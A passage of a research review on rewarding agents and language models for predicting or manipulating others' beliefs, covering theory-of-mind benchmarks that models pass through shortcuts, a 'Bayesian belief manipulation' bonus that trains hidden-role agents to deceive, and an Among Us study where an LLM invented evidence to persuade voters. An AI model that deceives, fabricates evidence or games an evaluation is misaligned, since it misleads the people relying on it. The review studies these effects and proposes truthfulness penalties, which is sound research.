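The prediction reward itself encourages such haste. It is the negative of an error, so it is never above zero, and each further step usually lowers the agent's total reward. The adversary can stop these losses by ending the episode. A fair test would compare it with an adversary that receives a fixed penalty per step and no reward for predicting beliefs. The green agents can't end an episode themselves, so their result is less open to this objection.

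### A false belief pays as well as a true one

As with the locked door, a stable false belief is as predictable as a true one. If the adversary is 95% sure that the target is on the left, a green agent that predicts this exactly gets the same reward whether the adversary is right or wrong.

The measure of error can add an incentive to make other agents certain. For a belief such as which landmark is the target, that measure is cross-entropy. If the training procedure compares probabilities, it averages the negative logarithm of each predicted probability, with the other agent's actual probabilities as weights. Even a perfect prediction then has a cost, which depends on how uncertain the other agent is. For a 50/50 belief, the cost is

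−0.5 × ln 0.5 − 0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.69

and for a 95/5 belief it is

−0.95 × ln 0.95 − 0.05 × ln 0.05 = 0.20

| Adversary's belief | Cost of a perfect prediction, squared error | Cost of a perfect prediction, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on each landmark | 0 | 0.69 |
| 95% on the target | 0 | 0.20 |
| 95% on the other landmark | 0 | 0.20 |

A green agent that already predicts perfectly can therefore reduce its prediction loss by 0.49 by making the adversary nearly certain of either landmark. (Averaging over the three agents divides this reduction by three, and λ then scales it.) The task reward determines which landmark it should be. According to Oguntola and colleagues, the green agents have an incentive to keep the adversary uncertain for as long as possible. But cross-entropy is higher when the adversary is uncertain, so the prediction reward pushes the green agents from concealing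 the target towards misleading the adversary. In a cooperative game, where a well-informed partner is more useful, the same term would favour telling the partner the truth.

The adversary can defend itself by predicting the green agents' beliefs. These agents usually know more about the target, so an adversary that correctly predicts what they believe has probably found it.

A designer can remove the reward for certainty by using squared error, or cross-entropy minus its value for a perfect prediction. A correct prediction then earns the same reward whether the other agent is ignorant or well informed. But an agent that has learned nothing stays at 50/50 and is easy to predict, so a predictor can earn the full reward by keeping others from finding anything out. If the designer wants the other agents to be well informed, the reward needs a separate term that penalises their errors, such as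 the belief misalignment penalty in the house game.

### A reward or a training loss

Researchers usually teach an agent to predict others by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra error that training reduces by adjusting the network directly. The belief units learn this way. An auxiliary loss improves the agent's predictions from what it observes, but gives it no incentive to observe more. Oguntola and colleagues chose a reward so that agents would also seek situations where they can predict others' beliefs.

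Other researchers have used losses. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents learn to predict their teammates' movements and future rewards. This is meant to make the network retain information about teammates that it might otherwise discard, and the agents don't need the predictor after training. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses weighted losses to train beliefs about the world and beliefs about other agents' beliefs, with ten times as much weight on beliefs about the world.

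The 2023 experiments by Oguntola and colleagues don't include a version that trains the same second-order predictions with a loss. The improvement might therefore come from the agents' choice of situations, as intended, or from a network that carries more information about the other agents. It is also unclear how the predictions improve during training. A reward normally changes how often an agent takes an action, but the predictions aren't actions, and the published training formula contains no direct correction for a wrong prediction.

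*Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues, provides some evidence that a prediction loss alone doesn't change behaviour. The agents can't access other agents' observations, even during training. Agents trained with this loss to predict others met them no more often than agents that made no such predictions. When Nguyen and colleagues added a reward for having other agents in view, the agents met more often and predicted one another's actions better.

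They also point out that an agent trying only to reduce its prediction error can cheat by going somewhere with no other agents, because an empty, unchanging scene is easy to predict. The reward in the pursuit game partly prevents this, since it scores predictions about every agent, whether or not that agent is in view. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding encounters instead of accuracy. This reward rises when the agent's task reward falls or when it predicts others badly, so the agent seeks out others mainly when it has something to learn. But an agent can also get more reward by following a partner whose behaviour it will never be able to predict.

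*ELIGN* (2022) rewards agents for being predictable instead of for predicting others. An agent receives a higher reward when its next action matches what its neighbours expect. This would discourage a sudden swap of landmarks, but not a deception in which the agent does exactly what the other side expects.

### When it helps to reason about others

An agent may gain little from modelling other agents' beliefs if it can learn from experience how they behave. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) tested this with simulated agents whose ability to reason about others was built in rather than learned through a reward.

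The agents play Colored Trails on a five-by-five board of coloured tiles. Each has a goal tile and four coloured chips, and can step onto a neighbouring tile by handing in a chip of the same colour. A player earns 50 points for reaching its goal, or loses 10 for every tile it falls short, and gets 5 for each unused chip. Before moving, two players, the allocator and the competitor, simultaneously offer trades to a third, the responder. The responder accepts the offer that gives it the most points or rejects both.

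In one example, the allocator would score −15 without a trade and the responder −5. The allocator offers to swap all its chips for all of the responder's, which would bring both to their goals and leave the responder with 55 points. The competitor's offer would leave the responder with 50. The responder takes the allocator's offer, which improves its score by 60 instead of 55.

De Weerd and colleagues number the agents by how deeply they reason:

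- A zero-order agent learns from past games which offers the responder tends to accept, without considering what anyone wants or believes.
- A first-order agent puts itself in the competitor's position, works out what it would offer there, and tries to make the responder a better offer. It has beliefs about another agent's beliefs, which makes it comparable to the agents in the pursuit game.
- A second-order agent also allows for a competitor that is doing the same to it.

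The simulations vary how much changes between games. In the most predictable version, the board, chips and goals always stay the same. In the next, each player gets a new goal every game, and in the least predictable, everything changes. A zero-order agent can learn good offers by repetition when nothing changes, but on a new board it can learn little from past acceptances. A first-order agent can still work out what the others want because it can see their goals and chips.

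Reasoning about others brought little benefit when the game was highly predictable. When more of the game changed, agents without this ability found it harder to predict the others, and agents with it scored higher. Deeper levels of reasoning also helped mainly when the game was less predictable.

This affects how far the pursuit game's results might extend. With only two landmarks, and an opponent whose policy stays fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, an agent can learn a lot by repetition. The prediction reward might therefore be more valuable with more landmarks or with opponents that keep changing. But agents in the pursuit game have to learn how to reason about others, which the agents in Colored Trails already know, and an unpredictable game could also make that learning harder. Colored Trails also tests how well players predict one another's decisions, not their beliefs about hidden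 facts, since every player can see the board, the chips and the goals.

### Belief questions for language models

Language models can be trained to predict beliefs using questions with known answers. The model reads a story about who saw what and is rewarded for correctly answering a question about what one of the characters believes. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The correct answer to "Where will Sally look?" is the basket. The story fixes the characters' beliefs, so the model can't earn more by making someone certain or keeping them ignorant, as an agent in the pursuit game can.

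In the question sets, levels are counted from the character's point of view. A first-order question is about what Sally thinks, a second-order question is about what Anne thinks Sally thinks, and a fourth-order question nests four characters' beliefs in this way.

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025; an earlier version was called *ToM-RL*), Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −2, with another point added for following the required format or subtracted for not following it. Although the training questions stopped at the third order, accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 24% to 86% for the smallest model and from 18% to 94.5% for one of the 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4o scored 46% on the same questions.

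High scores did not always come with better reasoning. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses were 88% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM, a set of nested-belief questions, almost doubled to 79%. The smaller models often just repeated the answer. One 7-billion-parameter model did track which characters knew what, and its reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini answer the questions, even after Lu and colleagues removed the concluding sentence. But models fine-tuned on the correct answers without any reasoning were about as accurate as those trained with reinforcement learning, and often more so. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model may be able to pass these tests without working through the characters' beliefs.

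### The same high score, read differently

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on every combination of three question sets. The model improved greatly on the sets it was trained on. On FANToM, which asks about conversations that people join and leave, accuracy rose from 27% to between 91% and 93%.

The improvement did not extend to OpenToM, a set of longer stories not used in training. The untrained model scored 59.2% when asked to reason step by step, and the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Training also barely helped with a new kind of question about the same FANToM conversations, which asked for a list of all the characters who knew something. The untrained model was right 43.0% of the time and the best trained version 45.9%.

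Sarangi and Salam also found very high accuracy on fourth-order questions, but took it as a sign that something was wrong. The table shows accuracy on Hi-ToM after training on questions of different orders.

| Questions used in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
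| Fourth order | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The untrained model mostly did worse as the nesting got deeper. The model trained on the first three orders did better with each added level, and best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen. Training on fourth-order questions alone made the model much worse at the simplest ones. A model that had learned to reason about nested beliefs should find it easier to work out what Sally thinks than what Anne thinks Sally thinks. Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model was exploiting a pattern in how the stories were generated.

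The two teams disagree less than you would expect from their papers' titles. Both found large gains on familiar question sets, and both doubted that high scores demonstrate an understanding of beliefs. Lu and colleagues were more optimistic about what their larger models had learned. But apart from a maths test, they evaluated the models on only one question set they hadn't drawn on for training, ToMi, and it has similar stories about moved objects.

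### A rule that answers 95% of the questions

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that most Hi-ToM questions can be answered correctly by naming the place where the object was when the outermost character left the scene. If the question is where Anne thinks Sally thinks the object is, the outermost character is Anne, and the rule ignores Sally. A model using this rule would correctly answer 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order questions, which were meant to be the hardest.

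Zhong and colleagues checked eight question sets. They asked a language model to propose such rules, tested the rules on other questions from the same set, and measured whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, gave the answer away. Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM failed. These four include every belief-question set that Lu and colleagues used and all three sets that Sarangi and Salam trained on. OpenToM, where Sarangi and Salam found no improvement, passed.

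Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 on OpenToM. The edited stories in the table have a small change that reverses the correct answer, such as "like" becoming "dislike". The training did not include ExploreToM or ToMATO, a set of conversations that also passed the check.

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | OpenToM, edited stories | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.0% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
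| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 83.1% | 66.0% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Reinforcement learning did best in every column, and the edited stories show that it relied less on superficial cues than fine-tuning did. Without the written reasoning, reinforcement learning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM. When Zhong and colleagues trained only on first-order questions, accuracy on second-order questions rose from 45.7% to 74.3% with reinforcement learning and to 65.3% with fine-tuning. Higher-order questions remained harder here, unlike on Hi-ToM.

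The evidence for a general skill is still modest. A gain of 43 percentage points on OpenToM carried over as a gain of only 3 points on ToMATO. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is larger, but some of it may come from shortcuts, because ExploreToM is one of the sets that failed the check. The results do show that the choice of questions can reverse a comparison of training methods. When Zhong and colleagues trained the same model on ExploreToM, reinforcement learning with written reasoning came last of the three methods, and all three made the model worse on Hi-ToM.

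Sarangi and Salam stood by their conclusion in a revised version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026). They report that models sometimes improve on unfamiliar question sets, but at unpredictable points in training, and that improvement on one set doesn't carry over to others. Hou, Huang and colleagues, in *ToM-Synth*, also argue that training on questions written for evaluation leads to narrow overfitting.

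### From a belief to an action

A model that correctly identifies what someone believes may still fail to predict what that person will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses a story about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a colleague replaces the oat milk with almond milk. To predict what Noor will do, the model has to infer her belief from what she saw, and her next action from that belief.

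Oh and colleagues trained models to write a short if-then rule before answering, for example that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. These models averaged 74.2% accuracy over four question sets, compared with 67.0% for models trained to reason freely. For the Qwen models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, the average advantage was 11 to 12 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, the two sets that had failed the check by Zhong and colleagues. It was 4 points on BigToM, which was not part of that check, and 2 on OpenToM. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the models finding shortcuts more efficiently.

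The reward can't rule this out, because it depends on the answer and the format, not on whether the rule is correct or whether the model used it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could earn a high reward with an uninformative rule. When they gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini, those from the larger models mostly improved its accuracy. Those from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer reduced it, even though these models had learned to give correct answers alongside their rules.

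## A hidden-role game that pays for misleading others

The prediction reward in the pursuit game is the same whether an agent uses its knowledge of others' beliefs to inform or mislead them. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded agents for misleading others. Their agents estimate what others believe about them and earn a bonus for actions that make the truth look less likely to those others.

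### Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues based their game, Rescue the General, on party games such as Werewolf, in which players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side. Soldiers from three teams move around a map of 32 by 32 tiles. Blue soldiers know the general's direction and have to drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes two of them. Red has to find and kill the general without knowing where to look. Green earns points by harvesting trees, and its score doesn't depend on what happens to the general. The main experiments use one red soldier, one green and four blue.

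| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red kills the general | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Blue rescues the general | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Time runs out | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Blue receives part of its 10 points early, for reaching the general and for each bit of progress towards the edge.

Red can see six tiles away, and green and blue can see five. Red also sees the team colours of the soldiers in view. Green and blue don't, so blue soldiers have to work out who their own teammates are. Soldiers can't talk; they can only move or shoot, and a single shot kills. Each soldier also has a personal colour, so others can remember what it did earlier. A blue soldier that mistakes red for a teammate may lead it to the general.

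### What an action gives away

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.25 to an agent's true role. When the observer sees the agent act, Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by

Bayes factor = probability of the action in the true role ÷ average probability of the action over all roles

The average uses the observer's current beliefs about the role as weights. A factor above 1 means that the action gave the role away, and a factor below 1 means that it made the true role look less likely. The bonus, which Aitchison and colleagues call Bayesian belief manipulation, is

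bonus = −ln(Bayes factor)

| | Revealing action | Misleading action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the true role | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability in the other roles | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average probability | 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.1625 |
| Bayes factor | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Observer's belief in the true role afterwards | 0.625 | 0.077 |
| Bonus | −0.92 | +1.18 |

The logarithms add up over time, so an agent's total bonus from one observer depends only on that observer's first and last beliefs. If the agent takes the revealing action and then the misleading one, the observer's belief rises from 0.25 to 0.625 and then falls to 0.29, and the total is ln(0.25 ÷ 0.29), or about −0.16. The agent therefore can't profit by repeatedly exposing and hiding its role.

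An observer who is already 99% sure of the role would hardly react to the misleading action, so it would earn only 0.03. Aitchison and colleagues count this as an advantage, because agents have little reason to keep deceiving someone who knows the truth. A drawback of the logarithm is that pushing an already deceived observer's belief from 0.01 to 0.001 earns 2.30, as much as pushing a belief from 0.5 to 0.05, although the first change would rarely affect what the observer does.

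The bonus also rewards concealment that creates no false belief, which falls short of deception. If an observer is correctly 90% sure that a soldier is red and then becomes undecided between the three teams, the soldier earns ln(0.9 ÷ 0.33), or about 0.99.

### What the observer thinks the agent can see

Red can't observe a blue soldier's beliefs, so it has to estimate them. Aitchison and colleagues give the example of red shooting east, where the general is standing, while a blue soldier watches. If blue knows the general is there and knows that red knows it too, the shot reveals red's team. If blue doesn't know the general is there, the shot might have come from a soldier of any team as far as blue can tell, so it reveals little. Red therefore needs a belief about what blue thinks red can see.

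During training, a separate network learns to predict what role each other agent thinks this agent has, and how that other agent would expect it to act in each role. Because training is centralised, the network can use the other agents' actual predictions as the correct answers. After training, the designer can discard this network because red's policy has learned which actions mislead.

The calculation assumes that observers know how each role behaves, which limits the average bonus. Suppose red takes the revealing action half of the time, while the other roles take it 10% of the time. Red loses 0.92 when it takes the action and earns 0.47 otherwise, for an average of −0.22. If red takes the action only 10% of the time, as the other roles do, its behaviour reveals nothing and it earns exactly 0. No policy averages more than that against an observer who knows the policy and sees what red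 sees. The weak signaller in the war game would also earn 0 for defending, since every signaller there defends.

The bonus can be positive on average only if the observer misjudges red's policy or what red can see, or if red misjudges the observer. Red earned high bonuses in training, but the bonus relies on red's own estimates, so blue's actual predictions are a better test of whether red misled anyone.

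### What red learned

Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of agents, with four runs of 300 million interactions in each. In one group, red received the bonus with a weight of 0.5, at which the bonus made up about a quarter of red's reward in early trials. In the other group, no agent received the bonus.

Across all players, blue assigned the true role a geometric average probability of 0.617 with the bonus and 0.707 without it. If the whole drop came from the single red soldier, the probability blue assigned to red's true role fell by about half. With four runs per group, the 95% confidence intervals (±0.08 and ±0.07) overlap, so the evidence is only moderate.

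According to Aitchison and colleagues, a blue soldier that relied on head counts alone would score 0.659. They conclude that the deceptive red soldier left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. This is doubtful, since 0.659 lies within the confidence interval around 0.617. The figure also doesn't match the size of the teams. A blue soldier knows its own role, and three of the other five soldiers are blue, one is red and one is green. Its geometric average from head counts would be

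(1 × 0.6³ × 0.2²)^(1/6) = 0.45

Unless the published figure uses a different kind of average, blue still learned something from watching the others.

The bonus had a small effect on the game. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale from −10 to 10. If every game had ended with the general dead or rescued, red would have won about 6% of games without the bonus and 14% with it. The difference appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against a deceptive red soldier but eventually did as well as before.

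Some of red's gain may also come from unprepared opponents. Aitchison and colleagues tested each red agent against blue teams from all eight runs, and half of those teams had never trained against a red soldier with the bonus.

### Deception without the bonus

Aitchison and colleagues also calculated the bonus that each agent would have earned if it had been eligible. Blue learned to act in ways that revealed its role, which makes sense because its members have to find one another. Red didn't learn to deceive without the bonus. Either deception is worth less to red than Aitchison and colleagues expected, or an effective deceptive strategy is hard to discover. The higher score with the bonus favours the second explanation, because it suggests that red could gain from deception but didn't learn to deceive unaided.

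Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a similar difficulty with language models in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They first rewarded a model only for winning. In Werewolf, its success rate peaked at about 88% during training but ended at 38%. In Avalon, another hidden-role game, it rose from 23% to 39% but averaged only 25%. A win or loss follows many statements and votes by several players, so it gives little information about which of them helped. Narrower rewards worked better. Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for identifying players' teams from a record of an Avalon game raised its accuracy from 55% to 78%. Rewards for swaying votes also worked, but the results depended more on how the reward defined success.

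Green, which has no stake in the general, did learn to hide its role without a bonus. It acted openly at first and became more deceptive during training. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass itself off as green, so green had to avoid looking green to keep blue from shooting it. This explanation fits the runs in which red had the bonus better than it fits those in which red never learned to deceive. The war game's test for intention could check this by making green immune to blue's shots. If green then stopped hiding its role, that would show it had been hiding to stay alive.

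### Reversing the sign

Aitchison and colleagues ask whether an "honesty bonus" would help blue cooperate, but leave this untested. The simplest version is their own formula without the minus sign, so that the revealing action earns 0.92 and the misleading one loses 1.18. (In the opposite direction, *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inverts a reward for informative messages to train the imposters in Among Us.)

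The reversed bonus would reward an agent for revealing its role, which is different from being honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines an honest agent as one that answers questions with what it believes. If soldiers could talk, a blue soldier could make its team obvious to everyone, collect the full bonus, and then lie about where the general is. A soldier whose movements are hard to interpret would earn no bonus, even though it made no false claim.

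The reversed bonus could also discourage useful behaviour. A blue soldier that walks away from the general to draw red off would lose reward for acting unlike a typical blue soldier. One that heads straight for the general makes its role clear to its teammates, but also shows red where to go. The formula counts only beliefs about roles, so it ignores what red learns about the general's location. Red can already see team colours, so its belief about the soldier's role wouldn't change.

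Blue may not gain much from such a bonus. A blue soldier's teammates already give it a 0.6 probability of being blue based on head counts, so it can earn at most ln(1 ÷ 0.6) = 0.51 from each of them. Blue also learned to reveal its role without any bonus. An honesty bonus might speed up that learning, but it would help less once blue had found a winning strategy.

### Tests in other games

A search found no test of an honesty bonus for blue in Rescue the General. Researchers have tested similar rewards in games without hidden enemies, where an agent benefits from being understood. In *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a leader knows which of four maze exits is correct, and a follower must infer it from the leader's movements. The leader earns a bonus when its latest move brings the follower's belief closer to the truth.

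Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a leader that can take a short route to its exit. The first five steps of that route could lead to either of two exits, so the follower has to follow behind, and the pair need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer route that makes its destination clear, the follower can take a shortcut, and the pair need only 16.

Without the bonus, the follower identified the exit correctly less than 70% of the time, and took nearly half of the journey to do so. A large enough bonus made it right almost every time and cut the time it needed by almost half. With the bonus weighted at 0.01, the agents scored 0.89, compared with 0.54 for agents that learned independently, though some of that gain may come from the method's separate procedure for inferring goals. Raising the weight to 0.1 made the follower recognise the exit even more reliably, but the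 score fell sharply, probably because the leader put too much effort into signalling. With another learning method, the bonus raised the success rate only from 15% to 20%.

An earlier reward of this kind guards against an agent that creates confusion in order to clear it up. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, compare a partner's new belief with the most accurate belief it has held so far:

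bonus = ln(new probability on the truth ÷ highest earlier probability on the truth)

If the partner's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.625, the agent earns 0.92. If the probability then falls to 0.29, the agent loses 0.75 and earns nothing for raising it back to 0.625. The agent would recover the 0.75 with the reversed bonus from Rescue the General.

Tian and colleagues tested this bonus in a game where a guide knows which of three landmarks a listener should go to, but can't speak. With the bonus, the guide learned to walk to the landmark, and the listener followed. Without it, the listener ignored the guide and waited in the middle of the landmarks. In bridge bidding, where partners learn about each other's cards only through their bids, pairs with the bonus learned more slowly at first but ended with higher scores.

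Aitchison and colleagues consider *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018), by Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the work most similar to theirs. Strouse and colleagues train an agent called Alice, who knows which of two corners of a grid holds a reward. They add a term that measures how much her actions reveal about the corner. In the terms of Rescue the General, it is the average logarithm of the Bayes factor for an observer who sees everything Alice does and starts from the same prior at each step. A positive weight on this term rewards her for revealing her goal, and a negative one rewards her for hiding it. Alice trains alone, so the designer doesn't need a model of whoever will be watching.

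With a positive weight, Alice moved left or right at once, depending on the corner. With a negative weight, she went straight up for as long as she could before turning. A second agent, Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching her, took about 30% longer to reach it when she hid it. In this game, Alice could hide her goal without taking a longer route. In a second game, Strouse and colleagues let her choose between a nearby key that opened one door and a more distant master key that opened both. When they rewarded hiding, she fetched the master key in about half of the training runs, giving up some of her own reward to hide her goal from Bob.

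### Letting the task reward choose the direction

Giving the belief reward a single sign is too crude when both allies and enemies are watching an agent. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, criticise Bayesian belief manipulation for always favouring deception and for scoring each step separately. The second criticism is weaker, because reinforcement learning adds up future bonuses, so an agent can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

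In their method, a network learns how much task reward tends to follow when observers hold particular beliefs about the agent. The training procedure then works out how the agent's actions would change those beliefs over several steps, and adjusts the policy to produce beliefs that lead to more reward. The agent therefore learns to reveal its role when being recognised helps it and to hide its role when being recognised hurts it, without a bonus for doing either.

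Sane and colleagues report that their method outperformed both Bayesian belief manipulation and ordinary PPO in hidden-role games, including Rescue the General. The gains were largest in games that mix cooperation and competition. In Rescue the General, however, the agent uses its own view of the game in place of every observer's view, so it can't plan to reveal its role to one soldier while hiding it from another. They model each observer separately only in their Avalon experiments.

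The method suits a designer who wants agents that win, but an agent trained this way will deceive whenever doing so increases its reward, like the signaller in the war game.

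## Among Us: rewarding messages that bring others closer to the truth

The leader in the maze and the guide among the landmarks earned a bonus for movements that made a partner's belief more accurate. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to messages in English in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to play a version of Among Us, a game in which a crew has to find the killer among its members.

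Four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms, and each player sees whoever is in the same room. The crewmates have tasks to complete and see nothing while working on one. The imposter kills crewmates but must wait between kills. When a player reports a body, everyone gathers to talk. Each player speaks twice, using at most 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) each time, and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crew wins by ejecting the imposter or finishing every task, and loses when only one crewmate is left.

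### Listening and speaking

Before the discussion and after each message, the game prompts every living crewmate for the vote it would cast, and records the probability the model gives to each player. The training procedure has access to the imposter's identity, so it can score these answers.

The listening loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a crewmate assigns to the true imposter. If that probability is 0.3, the loss is 1.20, and if it is 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Crewmates trained with this auxiliary loss learn which sightings and messages point to the imposter.

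The speaking reward goes to the crewmate that has just spoken:

speaking reward = summed belief after the message − summed belief before it

The summed belief is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the true imposter. If three crewmates are alive, and the speaker assigns 0.6 while the other two assign 0.3 each, the sum is 1.2. If a message then raises the other two to 0.7 each, the sum rises to 2.0 and the speaker earns the difference of 0.8, whether or not the message was true. Winning the game earns 1, so at the weight Sarkar and colleagues used, one persuasive message can earn almost as much as a win.

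### Where the gain came from

On a two-by-two grid with four tasks per crewmate, the original model and a 7-billion-parameter version each won less than 20% of their games. Models trained with reinforcement learning on wins and completed tasks did much better, but this training didn't teach crewmates to identify the imposter. Even a model that had already learned to listen lost that skill during the training and went back to voting for everyone with equal probability.

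Adding the listening loss sharply raised the crew's win rate. The crew won about twice as often with both the listening loss and the speaking reward as with reinforcement learning alone. Sarkar and colleagues describe the gain from the speaking reward as relatively small. Crewmates that had learned to listen already shared their suspicions without being rewarded for it.

Even that small gain may not come from the speaking reward, because the versions with and without it also weighted the listening loss differently. To keep training stable, Sarkar and colleagues set that weight to 3.0 with the speaking reward and 0.1 without it.

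Training on the listening loss alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at naming the imposter from 20% to 62%. A 169-million-parameter model reached 60% after the same training, compared with 22% for the largest untrained model.

### False evidence for a true accusation

The trained crewmates often accused the imposter by name and offered evidence, for example that Player Green was leaving the room where the body lay. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates sometimes invented this evidence, saying whatever was most likely to persuade the others to eject the right player.

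In one game, Yellow finds Purple's body in room (2,0). Green, a crewmate, then announces a body in room (1,0) and says that Red killed Blue. Blue is alive, and says on its next turn that it believes Red is the imposter. Green named the wrong room and victim but the right killer, and the crew votes out Red, who is the imposter.

The reward permits this because it measures only the listeners' belief about who the imposter is. The speaker loses no reward if the listeners also come to falsely believe that someone was in a particular room. Belief misalignment, the penalty in the house game, would count that error if the designer had included players' locations among the facts to check.

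Invented evidence can also be more persuasive than real evidence, so a speaker can earn more by lying even when they have something true and useful to say. Suppose a crewmate saw Green leave the room where the body was found. Reporting this raises two listeners' belief that Green is the impostor from 0.3 to 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.4. Falsely claiming to have watched the murder raises both to 0.8 and earns 1.0.

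The listening loss gives crewmates little reason to resist such claims, because it trains them only to identify the imposter. When a crewmate invents evidence against the real imposter, listeners who believe it lower their loss. They learn to be wary only when false evidence points to an innocent player.

An unsure crewmate also has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a listener suspects three players equally, while the speaker gives Green a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. If the speaker conveys exactly these probabilities, its average reward from this listener is 0.04. If it makes the listener certain that Green is the imposter, the average is 0.17. Rewarding the change in the logarithm of the listener's probability for the true imposter would remove this incentive, because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule. But a crewmate that knew Green was guilty could still earn more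 reward by inventing evidence.

It is less certain that the false statements were lies rather than mistakes. Sarkar and colleagues call them lies, but also say that small models may be unable to recall what they saw, and that larger models might or might not behave the same way. Training the model to predict the game's descriptions of each player's surroundings may also have contributed, because it had the side effect of making the model's messages resemble those descriptions. Some of the invented sightings could be imitations of that text. Sarkar and colleagues don't compare how often crewmates made false statements with and without the speaking reward, so how much the reward contributed is unknown.

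### What a penalty on false claims would need to observe

Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend training for truthfulness as future work. The obvious addition to the reward is a penalty based on how far a message's claims are from the truth. A program would have to extract the factual claims from each message and check them against the game's log, which records where everyone was and who killed whom.

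The log would not be enough, because a crewmate can assert something true that it has no grounds for. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes between true and justified beliefs when a model writes down its beliefs before acting in a game. In one method it tests, a judge compares these beliefs with the hidden state of the game, so it rewards a true claim even when the evidence doesn't support it. The paper's proposed method scores each belief against the exact probability that the evidence justifies.

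The same distinction matters for messages in Among Us. Suppose Green killed Purple in room (0,1), and the speaker only saw Green leaving that room. The speaker's record contains everything it has seen and heard.

| The speaker's message | Checked against the game's log | Checked against the speaker's record |
|---|---|---|
| "Green was leaving room (0,1)" | True | Supported |
| "I know that Green killed Purple" | Green did | Unsupported |
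| "Green was in room (1,0) with the body" | False | Unsupported |
| "Blue says Red was in room (1,0)", when Blue had lied about Red | False about Red | Supported |

A penalty based only on whether the events happened would miss the second message and might punish the fourth, which honestly reports someone else's lie. The training procedure can tell the two apart using the speaker's record, which it already has because the record is the text the model reads before it speaks.

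Suspicions need a different check, because "I think it's Green" may be sincere even if the speaker saw nothing. The penalty should compare the statement with the speaker's own belief, which the game's poll supplies. A crewmate that says it suspects Green while giving Green a probability of 0.05 in the poll is misreporting its suspicion. But the poll covers only the imposter's identity, not what a crewmate believes about who was in which room, so checking a claim about rooms against the game's record would penalise an honest mistake if the crewmate misremembered what it saw.

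In the example with two listeners, the penalty would have to exceed 0.6 for the true report to earn more than the invented murder. Crewmates might then replace details with remarks too vague to check, such as that someone is behaving suspiciously. They might also just repeat the imposter's name, which was enough to win one of the published games.

Honest crewmates would have a further advantage that the speaking reward doesn't account for. If crewmates reported only what they had seen, a false sighting would be strong evidence that the speaker was the imposter, but it is much weaker evidence when crewmates invent sightings too.

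### The silent crew

Messages can also help others find the imposter without containing evidence. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at the same time, the crewmates sometimes output only blank lines on their turns and ejected the only player who spoke, the imposter. In another version, the crewmates waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These crews won nearly every game at first, but an imposter that knew the rule could easily have beaten them.

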